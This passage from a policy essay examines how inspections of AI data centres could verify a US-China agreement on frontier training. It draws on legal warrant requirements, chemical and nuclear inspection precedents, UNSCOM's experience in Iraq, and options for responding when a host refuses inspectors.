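The American government cannot simply promise China entry to a private data centre. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which a treaty cannot override, protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if an employer refused them entry.

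Congress faced this problem when it put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998. Under the Convention, an international organisation based in The Hague inspects declared chemical plants, and any member state can request a challenge inspection elsewhere. The American law requires officials to ask for the owner's consent first. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. To get one, they mainly have to show that the plant falls under the treaty and that the inspectors chose it by neutral rules.

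A challenge inspection without the owner's consent requires a criminal search warrant that is based on probable cause and describes the place in detail. If the same rule applied to data centres, China would depend on American officials to make its case to an American judge. Those officials would need evidence, and the best evidence might come from a Chinese spy whom Beijing did not want to expose. The Convention also lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before giving them access to the site. In the example above, that is long enough to finish a prohibited run and start deleting the records.

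The 1998 law also allows the president to refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The Convention gives hosts no such general right in a challenge inspection, though it lets them use managed access to protect secrets. A president who used the exception could therefore comply with American law and still break the treaty. This conflict has remained mostly theoretical, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

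An AI agreement with the same exception would be much weaker. A government could call almost any data centre that trains the best models important to national security, and China would surely demand an equal right to refuse. The exception is easier to defend for a military hall inside a commercial site, provided the host must offer another way to check that hall.

Congress could reduce the warrant problem by requiring companies to consent to inspections in advance as a condition of government contracts. It could also try to regulate AI data centres so closely that routine visits needed no warrant. That might fail in court, because the Supreme Court said in 2015 that it had recognised only four industries as regulated closely enough, including mining and the sale of firearms. Companies would also want compensation for stolen secrets. The 1998 law lets owners claim it from the American government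 if international inspectors take their property, but a court would struggle to value a leaked algorithm.

The current administration seems unlikely to ask Congress for any of this. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA.

### What Chinese officials have said

As far as is known, Chinese officials have not publicly accepted or rejected data-centre inspections. Their general statements favour dialogue, the United Nations and equal treatment. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also described talks with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

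Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports this alongside China's objections to the American rule on renting chips, issued three days earlier. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which makes it easier for Beijing to link AI safety to chip controls.

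The People's Daily article *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* likewise presents the two countries as partners whose companies can profit together, citing a joint project between Lenovo and Nvidia. In this view, safety and access to technology should be linked. American officials usually try to separate them so that China cannot trade cooperation on safety for better chips.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That is an American interpretation, but the suspicion is understandable, because a limit on training would preserve the lead of the countries and companies that had already trained the best models. If the United States also kept restricting chip sales, China would be accepting inspectors under an agreement that helped keep it behind.

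Chinese law would be an obstacle, though probably not a decisive one. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The audit inspections showed that Beijing can give approval when it wants to. China also admits international inspectors to chemical plants, and it offered some of its civilian nuclear facilities for inspection in the 1980s. Inspections of that kind fit its stated preference for international bodies better than a visit by American officials would.

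### Could an international body inspect instead?

The inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency are the usual model for an AI inspectorate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, called safeguards, but places no such duty on the five recognised nuclear powers. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose them to commercial spying, while American and British competitors would be exempt.

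In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. The other three nuclear powers later made similar offers. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency decides which of them to inspect.

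These offers helped answer the complaint about unfairness, but they involved much less than the treaty required of other states. The agency has inspected only a handful of the more than 200 eligible American facilities at a time. Its budget is limited, and it learns little from checking that a civilian American reactor is not being used to make bombs, because the country already has thousands of warheads. The United States and Britain could also keep their military sites off the list.

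A voluntary offer of this kind could help persuade Malaysia or the UAE to accept AI inspections, since the United States and China would be opening some of their own data centres too. It would not be enough for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would want to see the other's most capable sites, and a national security exclusion would remove those first.

An international body might still reduce how much inspections reveal, by telling Washington only whether a Chinese site had complied. But it would need people who understood the largest training systems, and many of them work for American or Chinese companies. Without them the body might lack the skill to notice deception, but both governments would worry about the loyalties of any it hired.

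The inspections in Iraq had given them good reason to worry. The UN Special Commission, which searched for Iraqi weapons from 1991 to 1998, relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. From 1996 it also ran its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several intelligence services, to find out how Iraq was hiding material from inspectors. By 1998 the United States had taken over much of this work and controlled what the commission received from it.

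In March 1999 Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported a separate American operation. The commission used remote cameras to watch Iraqi sites, and American technicians had hidden equipment in the stations that relayed the pictures. According to Gellman's sources, the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications for American intelligence without the commission's knowledge. American officials argued that the United States had been helping the inspectors. Some of the eavesdropping did help them, but that does not justify using their cameras as cover.

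In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, hitting security organisations that the inspectors had been investigating. Iraq could reasonably suspect that information from the inspections had been used to choose the targets. It admitted no more UN weapons inspectors until November 2002. The UN replaced the commission with a new body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments should give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return.

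AI inspectors would use some of the same equipment, including cameras that send pictures out of the building. As a precaution, the inspecting state could deliver more devices than its inspectors need and let the host choose some at random to take apart. If two of twenty cameras contained hidden transmitters and the host dismantled ten, it would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one. The inspecting state would risk public embarrassment for a fairly small gain. The method works less well if the hidden function is in a chip that the host's engineers cannot read.

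Independent staff and equipment checks would improve on the arrangement in Iraq, but they would not remove the incentive to spy on the world's most valuable AI companies. An international body could make inspections more politically acceptable, especially to China. The host would still have to protect its secrets as if an American or Chinese intelligence officer were on the team.

### Responding to a refusal

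An agreement needs to specify what happens if the host refuses inspectors access. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat the refusal itself as a breach and presume that the host is hiding a violation, as in nuclear inspections. This would prevent a cheating state from escaping punishment by keeping inspectors out. But the presumption was wrong about Iraq, and it would also be wrong about a host that was protecting military work or waiting for a judge to sign a warrant.

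The first response could therefore be a standstill, in which the operator would stop the disputed chips, preserve their records and let inspectors seal the outside connections while the governments argued. New START had a similar rule that froze movement at a missile base once inspectors had named it. Stopping 10,000 chips would be expensive for a company, so the agreement would need to discourage frivolous requests, perhaps by limiting their number or making the inspecting state pay if it found nothing.

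If the host still refused entry, it could offer another way to answer the question, such as power records or a random check of the work on a trusted cluster. If the host refused these too, the inspecting state would have more reason to suspect a violation and could delay chip deliveries, bring back tariffs or turn away the host's inspectors. Turning away inspectors is easy to understand and costs nothing, but it would leave both governments knowing less when they most suspected each other.

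Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions and visa bans, and would allow coalition members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Combined pressure from the United States and China might well work against a small country. Enforcement seems much less likely to work against either of them, because they would be the first two members of the council governing the agreement, and neither could expect the other to help condemn its own violation.

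The threat of disruption could also make inspections harder to obtain, because each country would have to give the other a list of its large data centres and let inspectors learn where those centres get their power and cooling. A host that feared sabotage might leave some sites off the list, even if it intended to obey the limits on training.

A government that no longer believed the other was complying could also leave the agreement and resume the training it had given up, and its own companies would probably already be asking it to. Both governments would know this from the start, so each would have some reason to keep admitting the other's inspectors as long as it preferred the agreement to a race. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might also decide it needs no agreement, at least for a time, if export controls and strong security around its model weights preserve its lead.
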